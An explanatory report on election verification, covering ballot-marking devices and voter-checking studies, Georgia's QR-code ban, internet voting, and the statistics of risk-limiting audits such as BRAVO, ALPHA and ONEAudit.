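The attacker's skill and computing power therefore don't affect the result of the test. An AI agent may find a vulnerability in a day that would take a human team a year, but Rivest's test assumes the adversary has already broken into everything. If that adversary controls every scanner in a county where voters mark their ballots with pens, the scanners can report any totals the adversary likes, but the ink on the ballots stays the same, and people can count the votes by hand. To hide the fraud, the adversary would have to tamper with the paper ballots.

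Software independence only makes it possible to detect errors. Rivest counts a system of paper ballots and scanners as software independent even where no law requires an audit, so a state could use such a system and never learn that its totals were wrong. Each part of an election also has to be software independent. An electronic pollbook that keeps no paper record is not, because officials must trust its software to know how many people voted.

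Rivest also distinguished strong software independence, where officials can correct a wrong outcome without rerunning the election, from weak software independence, where they can only detect the error. Hand-marked ballots are strongly software-independent if officials keep them safe, because a recount gives the right result.

Ballot-marking devices are harder to classify. Rivest called them software independent on the assumption that enough voters would check their printouts, which researchers have since tested. He added that voters might need more education if the assumption proved false.

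### Five ways to record a vote

| Method | What makes the record | What a hand count can correct | What it cannot correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-marked paper ballot | The voter's pen | A scanner that misreads or miscounts | The voter's own slips |
| Marking device, with the scanner reading the text | A computer and printer | A scanner that misreads or miscounts | Text that differs from the voter's choices |
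| Marking device, with the scanner reading a QR code | A computer and printer | A scanner that miscounts, or a code that disagrees with the text | Text that differs from the voter's choices |
| Paperless machine | Computer memory | Nothing | Any wrong record |
| Internet return | The voter's phone or computer, then a server | At most, errors made after the office printed the ballot | Changes on the phone, on the server or before printing |

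Only a machine can read a QR code, so voters who check their printouts can confirm just the text beside it and have to trust that the two match. A hand count can test whether they match, because the people counting read the text. Without one, a false code could go unnoticed even if every voter checked the text carefully.

Removing the codes therefore solves only part of the problem. Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) lists four ways marking devices can fail, including printing a code that disagrees with the text and switching the voter's choice. If a device prints the wrong name and a matching code, the scanner, the recount and the audit will all show the same wrong vote.

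Louisiana still uses paperless machines, so nobody there can check the totals against a record the voters saw. Ballot-marking devices affect far more people. Roughly 23% of registered voters live in places that use only these devices for in-person voting, according to figures Gibson reported from the nonprofit Verified Voting.

### Whether voters notice a wrong printout

*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) reports the most detailed experiment. The researchers set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and recruited 241 people, telling them they would be trying a new type of voting machine. Participants voted in 13 contests from the city's 2018 midterm ballot. Every printout differed from the participant's choices in one contest. An observer recorded who looked at the printout for at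 least two seconds and who told a poll worker about the error.

Most people missed the error. Of the 91 participants who received no prompting, 40% looked at the printout and six (6.6%) reported the error to a poll worker. With so few people, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Showing all the candidates on the printout, rather than only the voter's choices, made no significant difference.

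The researchers then tried several ways of getting people to check.

| Prompt | Participants | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Spoken reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| After printing, a reminder that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing, a question about whether they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
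| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the reminder after printing | 13 | 100% | 39% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the question after printing | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign did not help, and 11 of the 30 people in that group never noticed it. The reminder that the paper was the official record got nearly everyone to look, yet only four of the 25 reported the error. People seem to glance at a printout without comparing it with anything. Those who spotted the change took about two minutes between printing and submitting the ballot, compared with 43 seconds for everyone else.

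A written list helped much more, probably because people no longer had to remember 13 choices. But the 86% rate comes from only 21 people, and the researchers had told them whom to vote for. Real voters would have to bring their own lists, such as a sample ballot filled in at home, and many wouldn't.

In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, 2022), researchers altered votes on the printouts and required participants to compare them with the list they had voted from. Detection was almost perfect, with four errors across 1,440 contests. Ballot length and the position of the altered contest made little difference.

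The two results are compatible, because Bernhard and colleagues measured whether people check their ballots and Kortum measured how well they check when they must. An election depends on both. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) had already separated these questions and concluded that voters mostly can check their ballots but mostly don't.

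Evidence from a real election also suggests that few voters check carefully. Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks watched voters at a polling place and found that half did not look at their printouts. The other half looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests, according to CITP Blog's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*. These voters had real votes at stake, which answers one objection to the library experiment. But the observers only timed how long voters looked, so they could not measure how many errors the voters would have caught.

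Another weakness of the laboratory studies is that the researchers chose the altered contests at random. In the library experiment, people were more likely to notice changes near the top of the ballot, where they knew the candidates. Registered voters and people who had voted before also noticed more often, though the sample was too small to be sure. An attacker need not choose contests at random, so the detection rate in an attack could be lower than the researchers measured.

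### A thousand altered printouts

Suppose 100,000 people vote on ballot-marking devices at 100 polling places. Faulty or hostile software alters 1,000 of the printouts, each time moving one vote from candidate A to candidate B. Voters who notice get a correct replacement. Each unnoticed alteration shifts the margin by two votes, because A loses one and B gains one.

| Share of affected voters who complain | Complaints | Complaints per polling place | Altered ballots counted | Shift in the margin |
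|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (no prompt) | 66 | Fewer than 1 | 934 | 1,868 votes |
| 14% (spoken prompt after printing) | 140 | 1 or 2 | 860 | 1,720 votes |
| 86% (candidate list and question) | 860 | 8 or 9 | 140 | 280 votes |

If A had won by 1,500 votes and voters were not prompted to check their ballots, the reported result would show B ahead by 368. A full hand count would also show B winning, because the paper ballots themselves would be wrong. If voters in the same race had marked their ballots by hand and a scanner had misread 1,000 of them, a full hand count would show that A won.

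About a third of the polling places, or more, would receive none of the 66 complaints, and most of the rest would receive only one. Some voters also complain because they touched the wrong name themselves. If one voter in 1,000 did so, officials would receive 100 complaints in an honest election and 166 in this one. An official could notice the increase only by collecting the reports from every polling place during the day and knowing how many to expect. That number is hard to know because ordinary mistakes vary with the layout of the ballot.

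Bernhard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a contest with a 1% margin and 1,000 voters per polling place. If voters corrected 20% of the misprints, an attacker could reverse the outcome while causing an average of 1.25 complaints per polling place. If they corrected 80%, the attacker would have to alter many more ballots to make up for the corrected ones, causing about 20 complaints per polling place.

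### What a complaint can prove

The computer scientists Andrew Appel and Richard DeMillo and the statistician Philip Stark argue that a deeper problem would remain even if voters checked their printouts more carefully. If a voter reports a wrong name on a printout, the poll worker can't tell whether the device misprinted the choice or the voter touched the wrong name. In the library experiment's exit survey, five of the 44 people who mentioned a discrepancy thought the mistake might have been their own.

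Election officials also have to account for false complaints. Someone trying to discredit an election could claim that a machine had switched their vote. A voter with a genuine complaint about a touchscreen would usually have no better proof than someone making a false one.

If officials accepted that some marking devices had misprinted ballots, they could not correct the result, because they would not know which other printouts were wrong and a recount would repeat the errors. They could only hold a new election, which could fail in the same way if it used the same devices. In Rivest's terms, these devices are at best weakly software independent, since officials can detect a fault but not recover the right outcome.

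Rivest's definition requires only that somebody could detect and report the fault. It doesn't require that a voter who detects it can convince an official, or that an honest official can show the public that nothing went wrong. Appel, DeMillo and Stark think an election needs both. Their standard seems better for a close race, in which the losing side will ask for evidence.

In Georgia's 2020 presidential race, for example, the full hand recount showed that the scanners had not reported the wrong winner. It could not show whether the touchscreens had printed what voters chose, as CITP Blog's *Georgia’s election certification avoided an even worse nightmare* explains. There is no evidence that the touchscreens misprinted anything, but an official who wants to rule it out has to rely on device tests and the absence of complaints.

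Experts disagree about how well those tests work. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, argued that reasonable auditing procedures could give officials confidence in the devices while keeping their benefits for voters. In live testing, for example, staff take a device out of use during the election, enter known votes and compare the printouts. Stark and Xie (2019), in *They may look and look, yet not see*, calculated that neither such tests nor watching for a rise in rejected printouts can reliably catch a problem large enough to change an outcome. One reason is that voters can interact with a device in far more ways than testers could try.

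Live testing is still worthwhile where voters have no other option, since it should catch a device that misprints often. It is weaker against software that misprints one ballot in 100, as in the example above. Staff who ran 50 random test ballots would have about a 60% chance of seeing no error, even if the software could not tell a test from a real vote.

### The case for marking devices

The strongest reason to keep marking devices is that some people cannot mark a paper ballot without one. A voter who is blind or cannot hold a pen can use a device with headphones or other controls and vote in private. A 2002 federal law requires an accessible machine at every polling place, though Princeton CITP says many are accessible in name only. Princeton CITP also cites surveys in which most voters with disabilities said they want to vote on paper.

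This is a reason to have a device at every polling place, but not every voter has to use one. If 5,000 of the 100,000 voters in the example used the devices, an attacker would have to change one in five of their printouts to alter 1,000, and even altering all 5,000 could not overturn a race that A had won by more than 10,000 votes. Offices that choose this approach have to keep the devices working. Poll workers who rarely set one up may not know how, and if only one person at a polling place uses it, the unusual ballot could reveal that person's vote. Inviting anyone who prefers a touchscreen to use it would reduce that risk.

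Marking devices also produce clearer ballots. Voters with pens sometimes circle a name, or cross one out and choose another, and a scanner may misread these marks. Joseph Kirk, who runs elections in Bartow County, Georgia, said the state's printed ballots leave little doubt about what the voter wanted. He expects hand recounts to shift the totals more if Georgia changes to pens, according to WABE's *A last-minute change to Georgia’s ballot QR code bill* (2026). Devices also make it easier to offer ballots in several languages, and vote centres don't have to stock every version.

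Stray marks are a problem, but they do less damage than misprints. People can usually look at an unclear mark and agree on what it means, and a polling-place scanner can warn voters who have chosen too many candidates. Voters' own mistakes also affect all candidates, though not always equally, while hostile software can make every error favour the same one.

Any county that uses the devices can afford to start prompting voters now. The library results suggest that a poll worker near the scanner should ask each voter whether they have checked every choice, and that the office should encourage people to bring a completed sample ballot. The researchers also recommend tracking reported errors, but caution that nobody has shown these measures to work well enough in a real election. Until somebody does, they consider hand-marked ballots the safest choice.

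### Georgia's ban on counting QR codes

Georgia paid $107 million in 2019 for its present touchscreens and scanners. The scanners count the QR code on each printout. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 189* (2024) made the printed text the official vote and barred scanners from counting a QR code, bar code or similar coding. The ban was due to begin on 1 July 2026, four months before the midterms.

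Lawmakers then repeatedly failed to fund a change. The secretary of state's office proposed keeping the QR codes and verifying the results by running text-recognition software on the scanned images of the ballots. Appel, in CITP Blog's *Ballot tabulation by uploading scanned images for OCR is quite insecure*, called the plan insecure and probably illegal. The images also come from the scanners, so the check would compare one computer record with another. It might catch an accidental mismatch between code and text, but an intruder who could alter the images could defeat it.

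By June 2026 Georgia had equipment that it could not lawfully use after the end of the month. The Georgia State Election Board (2026) directed all 159 counties to use emergency paper ballots if lawmakers did not delay the ban, except for voters who needed an accessible device. A sudden change in every county would have put pressure on printing, training and storage at the same time.

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 3EX* (2026) moved the start of the ban to 1 January 2028 and set up a committee to recommend a new system by 31 January 2027. Lawmakers passed the bill in a special session on 23 June, and the governor signed it two days later. A late amendment directed the committee towards hand-marked ballots printed at the polling place for each voter, but lawmakers can still choose something else and have to find the money.

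Delaying the ban was the safer decision by that stage. Mark Lindeman of Verified Voting, which supports hand-marked ballots, told the Georgia Recorder that he did not see how any proposal to make the change in 2026 could work. He also warned against relying entirely on printing ballots on demand, because Election Day is the last chance to vote. Many states that print on demand still keep preprinted ballots for that day. Without them, a failure in the printer or in the computer that selects which ballot to print could stop people from voting, even though they mark their ballots by hand.

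In the meantime, the law requires officials to conduct risk-limiting audits, which are hand checks of randomly drawn ballots, in more contests. The state must also recount every ballot by hand in a race for any of eight statewide offices if the race appears first or second on the ballot and the margin is within 0.5% (Billard and Emerson, 2026). Contests for the US Senate and House are exempt (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026, *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*). Democrats objected that a full hand recount could cast doubt on legitimate results, since it is slow and more prone to error.

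Georgia therefore counted the November 2026 midterms from QR codes. On 12 November the state began a record 20 audits, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). Officials later said they had counted more than a million ballots by hand and the results matched in 99.98% of the votes checked, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). This match is strong evidence that the codes agreed with the printed text. As in 2020, no audit of the paper could show whether the text agreed with what voters had selected on the screen.

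### Returning ballots over the internet

Internet voting means sending a marked ballot back through an app, a website or email. Some states allow it for voters overseas or in the military. Supporters can point out that postal ballots sometimes arrive too late to count, as about 20,000 did in Washington State's August 2026 primary.

In January 2026, 21 computer scientists who specialise in election security signed a statement on CITP Blog titled *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*. They identified three places where hostile software could change a vote: the voter's phone or computer, the server that receives the ballot, and the election office's computers if it prints ballots for scanning. Their main concern was that one attacker anywhere in the world might alter a very large number of internet ballots at once, whereas large-scale fraud with postal ballots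 takes many people and usually ends in prosecution. AI agents reduce the human labour needed for this kind of remote, repetitive work.

The signers were repeating a long-standing view. In 2018 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that voters should not return marked ballots over the internet at that time (Verified Voting, 2024). Some signers, including Appel, Halderman and Stark, have also criticised marking devices for years. Rivest's signature matters because he had earlier made one of the best arguments for voting systems that use cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information with codes.

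In an end-to-end verifiable voting system, the voter's device encrypts the vote so that only someone with the right key can read it, and gives the voter a tracking code. The election office publishes all the encrypted votes. Voters can look for their own code on the list, and anyone can check a mathematical proof that the announced totals match the list, without learning how any person voted. In some designs, voters can also ask the device to decrypt a trial vote to check that it encrypted their choice correctly. They then discard that vote and cast a new one.

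In 2008 Rivest listed paper records and cryptographic voting as the two main kinds of software-independent system, and judged most of the recent cryptographic designs strongly software-independent. A hand count of paper ballots depends on officials keeping them safe, and an audit usually checks only a sample, but a cryptographic proof covers every vote and any outsider can check it at home. A voter abroad could also find out within minutes whether their ballot had arrived.

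Rivest's 2008 examples mainly involved a polling place, where voters who found an error could vote again on the spot. Voting by phone at home loses much of that protection. According to the 2026 statement, hostile software could make the checking app show false results, and a separate checking app would help only the few voters who used it. If 3% of voters checked and an attacker altered 1,000 votes, about 30 people would find out and 970 altered votes would stand. Those 30 people could not prove the fraud to officials, and voters who complain about marking devices have the same problem.

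Checking also conflicts with secrecy. A voter who could prove to an official how they voted could also prove it to someone buying votes. Designers avoid this by giving voters a receipt that doesn't prove how they voted, but this makes the checking harder for ordinary people to follow.

The statement was partly a response to VoteSecure, an open-source system that the company Free and Fair developed for the Mobile Voting Foundation. The foundation had announced that secure mobile voting was "within reach". After critics described flaws, two of the developers, Joe Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman, replied that they shared many of the critics' goals but disagreed about what is achievable when people vote unsupervised. Their answer is reasonable if the alternative is an emailed ballot with no checks, but it gives little reason to offer mobile voting to people who can use paper.

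Estonia is the usual counterexample, because its citizens can vote online in national elections. In a comment under the statement, one of the signers responded that Estonia relies on national identity cards with built-in cryptography, which the United States lacks. The signer credited Estonia with withstanding Russian cyberattacks but warned that its system still requires trust in the government and in voters' own computers. Estonia has run internet elections for years without a publicly known disaster, but that does not rule out unnoticed changes to votes on voters' computers.

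For voters abroad, a safer compromise is to send the blank ballot electronically and have the voter print, mark and post it. This halves the postal delay and leaves a paper record, though it does little to help voters who cannot handle paper.

Unlike paper ballots, cryptographic voting also depends on no one being able to solve certain mathematical problems fast enough to break the codes. On 5 December 2026, "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They described no immediate threat to the public, and said that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected.

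The announcement doesn't show that any voting system is broken, and designers could move future elections to the newer standards. But an office cannot withdraw encrypted votes it has already published. Anyone could keep a copy and, if the encryption failed years later, might learn how people had voted. A weakness in the mathematics behind the proofs could also let someone forge a convincing but false total. Having people count hand-marked ballots avoids both problems because the count does not depend on cryptography.

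## How a risk-limiting audit works

A full hand count of the paper ballots shows whether the machine count produced the right winner, but it is slow and usually confirms the reported result. A risk-limiting audit begins with a small random sample of the ballots. It grows into a full hand count only if the sample fails to provide strong evidence that the reported winner won.

### What the risk limit means

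Officials start by assuming that the reported winner did not win. They draw paper ballots at random, read them, and calculate how unlikely the sample would be if that assumption were true. They stop once the sample is unlikely enough to reject the assumption. If that never happens, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result if the two disagree.

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop early when a full hand count would have shown a different winner. If the risk limit is 5% and the reported winner really lost, the audit has at least a 95% chance of going on to a full hand count.

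Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, warn against reading a 5% risk limit as a 5% chance that the result is wrong. The chance of a wrong final result also depends on how often the machines name the wrong winner. Suppose the machines named the wrong winner in 10 out of 1,000 contests, and officials audited all 1,000 at a 5% risk limit. On average, at most 0.5 wrong results would survive, or one per 2,000 contests. The 990 correct results would stand, because an audit changes a result only after a full hand count.

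Officials can also stop sampling at any time and count every ballot. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) points out that this cannot raise the risk, because a full count always finds the winner that the paper ballots show.

### Ballot polling

The simplest kind of audit is ballot polling, which works like an opinion poll of the paper ballots. Officials need to know who reportedly won and where the ballots are, but need no other data from the voting system. The best-known method is *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012).

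BRAVO keeps a running product, T, which starts at 1. Let s be the reported winner's share of the valid votes. Each ballot then changes T as follows:

- a vote for the winner multiplies T by 2s
- a vote for the loser multiplies T by 2(1 − s)
- a ballot with no valid vote leaves T unchanged

The audit stops when T reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a 5% limit.

Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob by 55% to 45%. A vote for Alice multiplies T by 1.1 and a vote for Bob multiplies it by 0.9. The first ten draws might go like this:

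| Draw | Vote | Multiplier | T after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | Alice | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| 3 | Bob | 0.9 | 1.09 |
| 4 | Alice | 1.1 | 1.20 |
| 5 | Alice | 1.1 | 1.32 |
| 6 | Alice | 1.1 | 1.45 |
| 7 | Bob | 0.9 | 1.30 |
| 8 | Alice | 1.1 | 1.43 |
| 9 | Bob | 0.9 | 1.29 |
| 10 | Alice | 1.1 | 1.42 |

Alice has seven of the ten votes, but T is still far below 20. Ten ballots are weak evidence, since a tied contest would often produce a sample like this one. Even if every sampled ballot were for Alice, T would not reach 20 until the 32nd.

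The average number of ballots needed, if the reported shares are right, is approximately

(ln 20 + ½ ln 2s) ÷ (s ln 2s + (1 − s) ln 2(1 − s))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top line is roughly the distance T has to climb on a logarithmic scale, and the bottom line is how far an average ballot moves it. For 55–45, this is 3.043 ÷ 0.00501, or about 608 ballots. For a one-point margin, 50.5–49.5, the average ballot moves T only a hundredth as far, and the audit needs about 60,000 ballots.

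The number of ballots an audit needs varies widely by chance. According to the online calculator *rlacalc*, about a quarter of polling audits need at most 41% of the average, or about 250 ballots in the 55–45 contest. One in ten needs more than twice the average, and one in a hundred needs more than four times. An office that budgets for 608 ballots should have a plan for 2,500.

The number of ballots cast has little effect on how many an audit must sample, unless the sample is a large part of the total. Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1% of California's 13.7 million votes in 2008, and Lindeman and Stark calculated that a ballot-polling audit could have confirmed his win at a 10% risk limit with roughly 97 ballots. Across 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008, Lindeman and colleagues found that the median expected sample was 307 ballots per state. But a county of 100,000 voters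 with a one-point margin would do better to count every ballot, because finding 60,000 at random takes longer than counting them all in order.

### Why officials can check after every ballot

Repeated checking makes an ordinary statistical test unreliable, because each check gives a wrong result another chance to pass. BRAVO avoids this through a property of the running product.

If Alice and Bob actually tied, each draw is equally likely to multiply T by 1.1 or by 0.9. Those two numbers average 1, so the expected value of T after the next draw equals its current value. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

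Imagine 1,000 gamblers who each start with $1, play this game and go home if they ever reach $20. Because the game is fair, they will still hold $1,000 between them on average. None of them can fall below zero, so on average no more than 50 can have gone home with $20. Fifty out of 1,000 is 5%. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general rule, which is now called Ville's inequality:

the chance that T ever reaches 1/α is at most α

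Here α is the risk limit. The word "ever" allows officials to check after each ballot, or after each hundred, and stop as soon as T reaches 20.

If Bob really won, the game is worse than fair and T tends to shrink. For instance, if Alice had only 48% of the vote, T would have less than a 1% chance of ever reaching 20. The 5% figure is for the worst case, which in a two-candidate contest is typically an exact tie, according to *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020).

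### SHANGRLA and ALPHA

BRAVO works badly when Alice won by less than the machines reported, because its multipliers depend on the reported shares. If she had 52% of the vote instead of the reported 55%, T would tend to fall slowly, and the audit would have about a 45% chance of ending in a full hand count that only confirmed her win. Lindeman and Stark's version reduces the problem by setting the multipliers as if the winner's share were one percentage point lower than reported.

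Real elections also have more than two candidates, and some let voters rank them. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) introduced SHANGRLA, a single framework for nearly all of these cases. It gives every ballot a score. In a contest between Alice and Bob, a vote for Alice scores 1, a vote for Bob 0 and anything else ½. Alice won if and only if the average score of all the ballots is above ½.

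A contest with more candidates needs one such claim for each pair of a reported winner and a reported loser. If five people stand for two seats, officials test six claims, pairing each of the two winners with each of the three losers. They can test all six on the same ballots, each at 5%, without tightening the limit, because a wrong result makes at least one claim false and the audit could stop early only by wrongly accepting that claim.

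In instant-runoff contests, voters rank candidates and officials eliminate the weakest one at a time. Audits can break these contests into sets of two-way claims too, as San Francisco tried in a pilot audit in November 2019. Ranked contests for several seats are harder to audit, and *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) extends risk-limiting audits to one such system.

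Stark's *ALPHA* (2022) replaced BRAVO's fixed multipliers with ones that can change as the audit goes on. In its general form, each ballot multiplies T by

1 + λ(x − ½)

where x is the ballot's score and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.2, a vote for Alice gives 1.1 and a vote for Bob gives 0.9, so BRAVO for a 55–45 contest is a special case. ALPHA sets λ from the ballots officials have already read. If the first few hundred suggest that Alice's lead is smaller than reported, the bets get smaller and T can keep growing. The auditors must fix each bet before they see the next ballot. Otherwise they could bet on a result they already knew, and the game would no longer be fair.

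ALPHA also works when officials never draw the same ballot twice. The ½ in the formula then becomes the average score the remaining ballots would have if the contest were tied. For example, if 1,000 people voted and the first 100 ballots drawn were 60 for Alice and 40 for Bob, the other 900 would have to average 0.489 for a tie.

### Ballot comparison

Ballot comparison uses cast-vote records, which list the choices the scanner read from each ballot. Officials first add up the records to check that they give the reported totals. If they don't, the audit can't go ahead. Officials then draw records at random, find the matching paper ballots, and check whether a person reads the same votes on them.

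A comparison audit takes far fewer ballots than a polling audit because nearly every ballot should match its record. In a polling audit of a 55–45 contest, about 45% of the sampled ballots count against the winner even if the machines worked perfectly.

Suppose 100,000 people voted and Alice's reported lead is 10,000. If Bob really tied or won, the records must overstate Alice's lead by at least 10,000 votes. One false record can add at most two votes to her lead, by showing a Bob ballot as a vote for Alice, so at least 5,000 records, or 5%, would have to be false. If auditors draw 61 ballots at random, the chance that none of them has a false record is at most 0.95^61, or about 4.4%.

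The usual test allows for occasional errors, so its formula is slightly different. If the sample contains no discrepancies, the number of ballots needed at a 5% risk limit is

ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − m/2.0781)

where m is the diluted margin, meaning the winner's lead divided by all the ballots cast, including those left blank in that contest. The number 2.0781 is a little more than the two votes that a single false record can add. The small excess means that one such error makes T much smaller but doesn't reduce it to zero.

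| Reported result | Ballot polling, average | Ballot comparison, no discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | About 608 ballots | 61 ballots |
| 50.5–49.5 | About 60,000 ballots | About 620 ballots |

When the margin is one-tenth as large, a comparison audit needs about ten times as many ballots, while a polling audit needs about a hundred times as many. Polling audits are therefore adequate when the margin is wide, and comparison audits matter most in the close contests that people are likely to dispute.

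Discrepancies that favoured the reported winner increase the sample, and larger ones increase it more. Suppose Alice is the reported winner. If the scanner recorded a vote for her on a ballot that a person reads as blank, it overstated her lead by one vote. Under Lindeman and Stark's rule, an error like this adds 14 ballots to the sample when the diluted margin is 10%, and a two-vote error adds 70. With a 1% margin, the figures are 140 and 700. Errors that went against Alice make the sample somewhat smaller.

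One-vote errors are normal with hand-marked ballots, but two-vote errors should be very rare, because a working scanner should not record one candidate's vote as another's. An office that finds a two-vote error should investigate the cause, even if the audit confirms the winner.

### Batches without linked records

Many American election offices can't run a full comparison audit because they can't match each record to its ballot. Modern systems usually link the two for mail ballots, but polling-place scanners are designed to break the link to protect ballot secrecy.

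Officials have had two ways round this. They could ignore the records and use polling for everything, or they could draw whole batches and count all the ballots in each one. Counting batches is a lot of work in a close contest. With a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit in Connecticut, it would mean reading more than 500,000 ballots, against about 1,200 for ballot comparison, according to Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*. (The 1,200 is higher than the 620 above, probably because it allows for a few discrepancies.)

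*Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (Stark, 2023) introduced a third method, ONEAudit. When a ballot has no linked record, the auditors compare it with the average score the scanner reported for its batch. Suppose the scanner reported 700 votes for Alice and 300 for Bob in a batch of 1,000. A ballot for Alice scores 1 and a ballot for Bob scores 0, so the reported average is 0.7. Each Alice ballot is 0.3 above that average, and each Bob ballot is 0.7 below it. If the scanner's totals were right, these differences cancel out exactly over the whole batch. If the scanner inflated Alice's total, they don't cancel, and a random sample will tend to reveal the excess.

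ONEAudit works best when batches are lopsided. If everyone in a batch voted for Alice, the reference score is 1 and the check is as effective as a comparison with individual records. If the batch split evenly, the reference score can't match any single ballot, and the auditors need a larger sample.

Spertus, Glazer and Stark (2025), in *Dice, but don’t slice*, simulated contests with 200,000 ballots, half of them with linked records. With the best choice of bets, ONEAudit needed an average of about 210 to 310 ballots for a 55–45 result and about 18,000 to 25,000 for a one-point margin. ONEAudit is clearly better than polling, but at the one-point margin it needed about 30 to 40 times as many ballots as a comparison audit with a linked record for every ballot.

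Mail voting helps because it produces linked records. In San Francisco's 2024 election for mayor, about 1.39 million of the 1.6 million ballot cards came by mail, and Daniel Lurie won the final round by 55% to 45%. Assuming the scanners had made no errors, Spertus and colleagues estimated that 80% of audits at a 5% risk limit would finish within 111 cards, compared with 192 or 211 under older ways of setting the bets. Dividing the ballots into groups and sampling each group separately, which some state laws require, increased the workload in their simulations.

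### How a public seed protects the draw

The draw must be random, and the public must be able to see that it was. Officials usually roll dice in front of observers to generate a seed, a long number that determines the whole sample. A published computer program then turns the seed into a list of ballots.

*SOBA* (2011) describes the arithmetic for selecting ballots. The program produces a series of fractions between 0 and 1. The auditors multiply each one by the total number of ballots and round up. Suppose an office has 71,026 ballots, with 227 in the first box and 903 in the second. If the program gives 0.0070, the result is 497.2, which rounds up to 498. Ballot 498 is the 271st in the second box. Anyone with the seed, the program and the ballot manifest, which lists how many ballots are in each box, can repeat the calculation and get the same list.

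Officials must finalize the results, the manifest and the cast-vote records before they roll dice to generate the seed for the random sample. An attacker who already knew the sample could leave those ballots' records accurate and falsify others. The seed also has to be long. If it had only four digits, an AI agent could work out all 10,000 possible samples in advance and put the false records where the fewest samples would include them. Twenty rolls of a ten-sided die give 100 billion billion possible seeds, too many to try.

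Given these precautions, a more capable attacker has no better chance of getting a false result past the audit. Suppose an AI agent controls every scanner and the election management system in a state. It can invent any totals and records, but it must commit to them before anyone rolls the dice to select the sample. If it reports a wide margin for the wrong candidate, it needs many false records, and a small sample will probably find one. If it reports a narrow margin, it needs fewer false records, but the audit draws more ballots. Either way, its chance of success is at most 5%.

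Fuller and colleagues express this as a game between an auditor and an adversary who sees all the ballots, sorts them into batches, labels them and writes the cast-vote records. The proof assumes no limit on the adversary's skill or computing power, and the only randomness is in the auditor's draws. The guarantee also covers programming errors and misconfigured scanners, because the calculation doesn't depend on the cause of the error.

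An attacker who wants to cause delay and expense is in a better position than one who wants to change the winner. By planting discrepancies, an AI agent could push an audit towards a full hand count shortly before a legal deadline. The hand count would still give the right winner if officials had the staff and time to finish it.

### What the guarantee depends on

| What must hold | What goes wrong if it fails |
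|---|---|
| The paper shows what voters chose, and nobody has altered, added or removed ballots | The audit can confirm the wrong winner, because it checks the count against bad paper |
| The manifest lists every ballot and does not rely on the voting system | Nobody can draw the missing ballots, so errors among them stay hidden |
| Nobody can predict the seed, and officials fix the results first | An attacker can falsify only the records that the audit will not check |
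| People read each ballot correctly, preferably without seeing the machine's record first | They may repeat the machine's mistakes or add their own |
| The audit software selects the right ballots and calculates T correctly | It could choose harmless ballots or report that the audit may stop too early |
| Officials continue until T reaches the limit or they have counted everything, and the full count is binding | The procedure becomes a spot check with no known risk limit |

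The most important condition is that the paper is trustworthy. Stark argues that an audit of untrustworthy paper can't limit the risk of a wrong result. It can still show that the scanners counted the paper correctly, which is a useful but much weaker finding. The paper could be untrustworthy because a ballot-marking device printed the wrong votes or because the storeroom was badly guarded. Lindeman and Stark therefore recommend a separate check of seals, logs and ballot numbers before the audit, and say that without it the audit "might be mere theater".

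Small errors in the manifest are harmless if the contest was not close, but an error about as large as the margin can break the guarantee. In a county where Alice won by 1,000 votes out of 100,000, a forgotten box of 1,000 ballots could erase her lead. To catch such errors, officials can compare the manifest with the number of people who voted and count the ballots in each box they open. If the draw selects a ballot that nobody can find, *SOBA* counts it as a vote for the runner-up, so lost ballots can make the audit longer but can't help the reported winner.

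The audit software is an obvious target for an AI agent because it probably runs on an ordinary office computer. But outsiders can check everything it does, which they can't do with the software in a scanner. The list of ballots depends only on the seed, the program and the manifest, so an observer can generate it on a different computer with separately written software. T is simple enough to calculate that Lindeman and Stark suggest using pencil and paper. An observer who writes down each vote as officials read it out can work out when the audit should stop.

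This protection works only if someone recalculates the sample from the seed and manifest the office publishes. Otherwise, tampering with the audit software could go unnoticed. The check is harder in a comparison audit because observers need the cast-vote records, and publishing those can put ballot secrecy at risk.

### Cheaper preparation

The sample sizes above leave out much of the work. To build a manifest without trusting the scanners, staff normally have to count the ballots in every box. Fuller and colleagues estimate that this takes 95% to 99% of the total time in large states when the margin is moderate.

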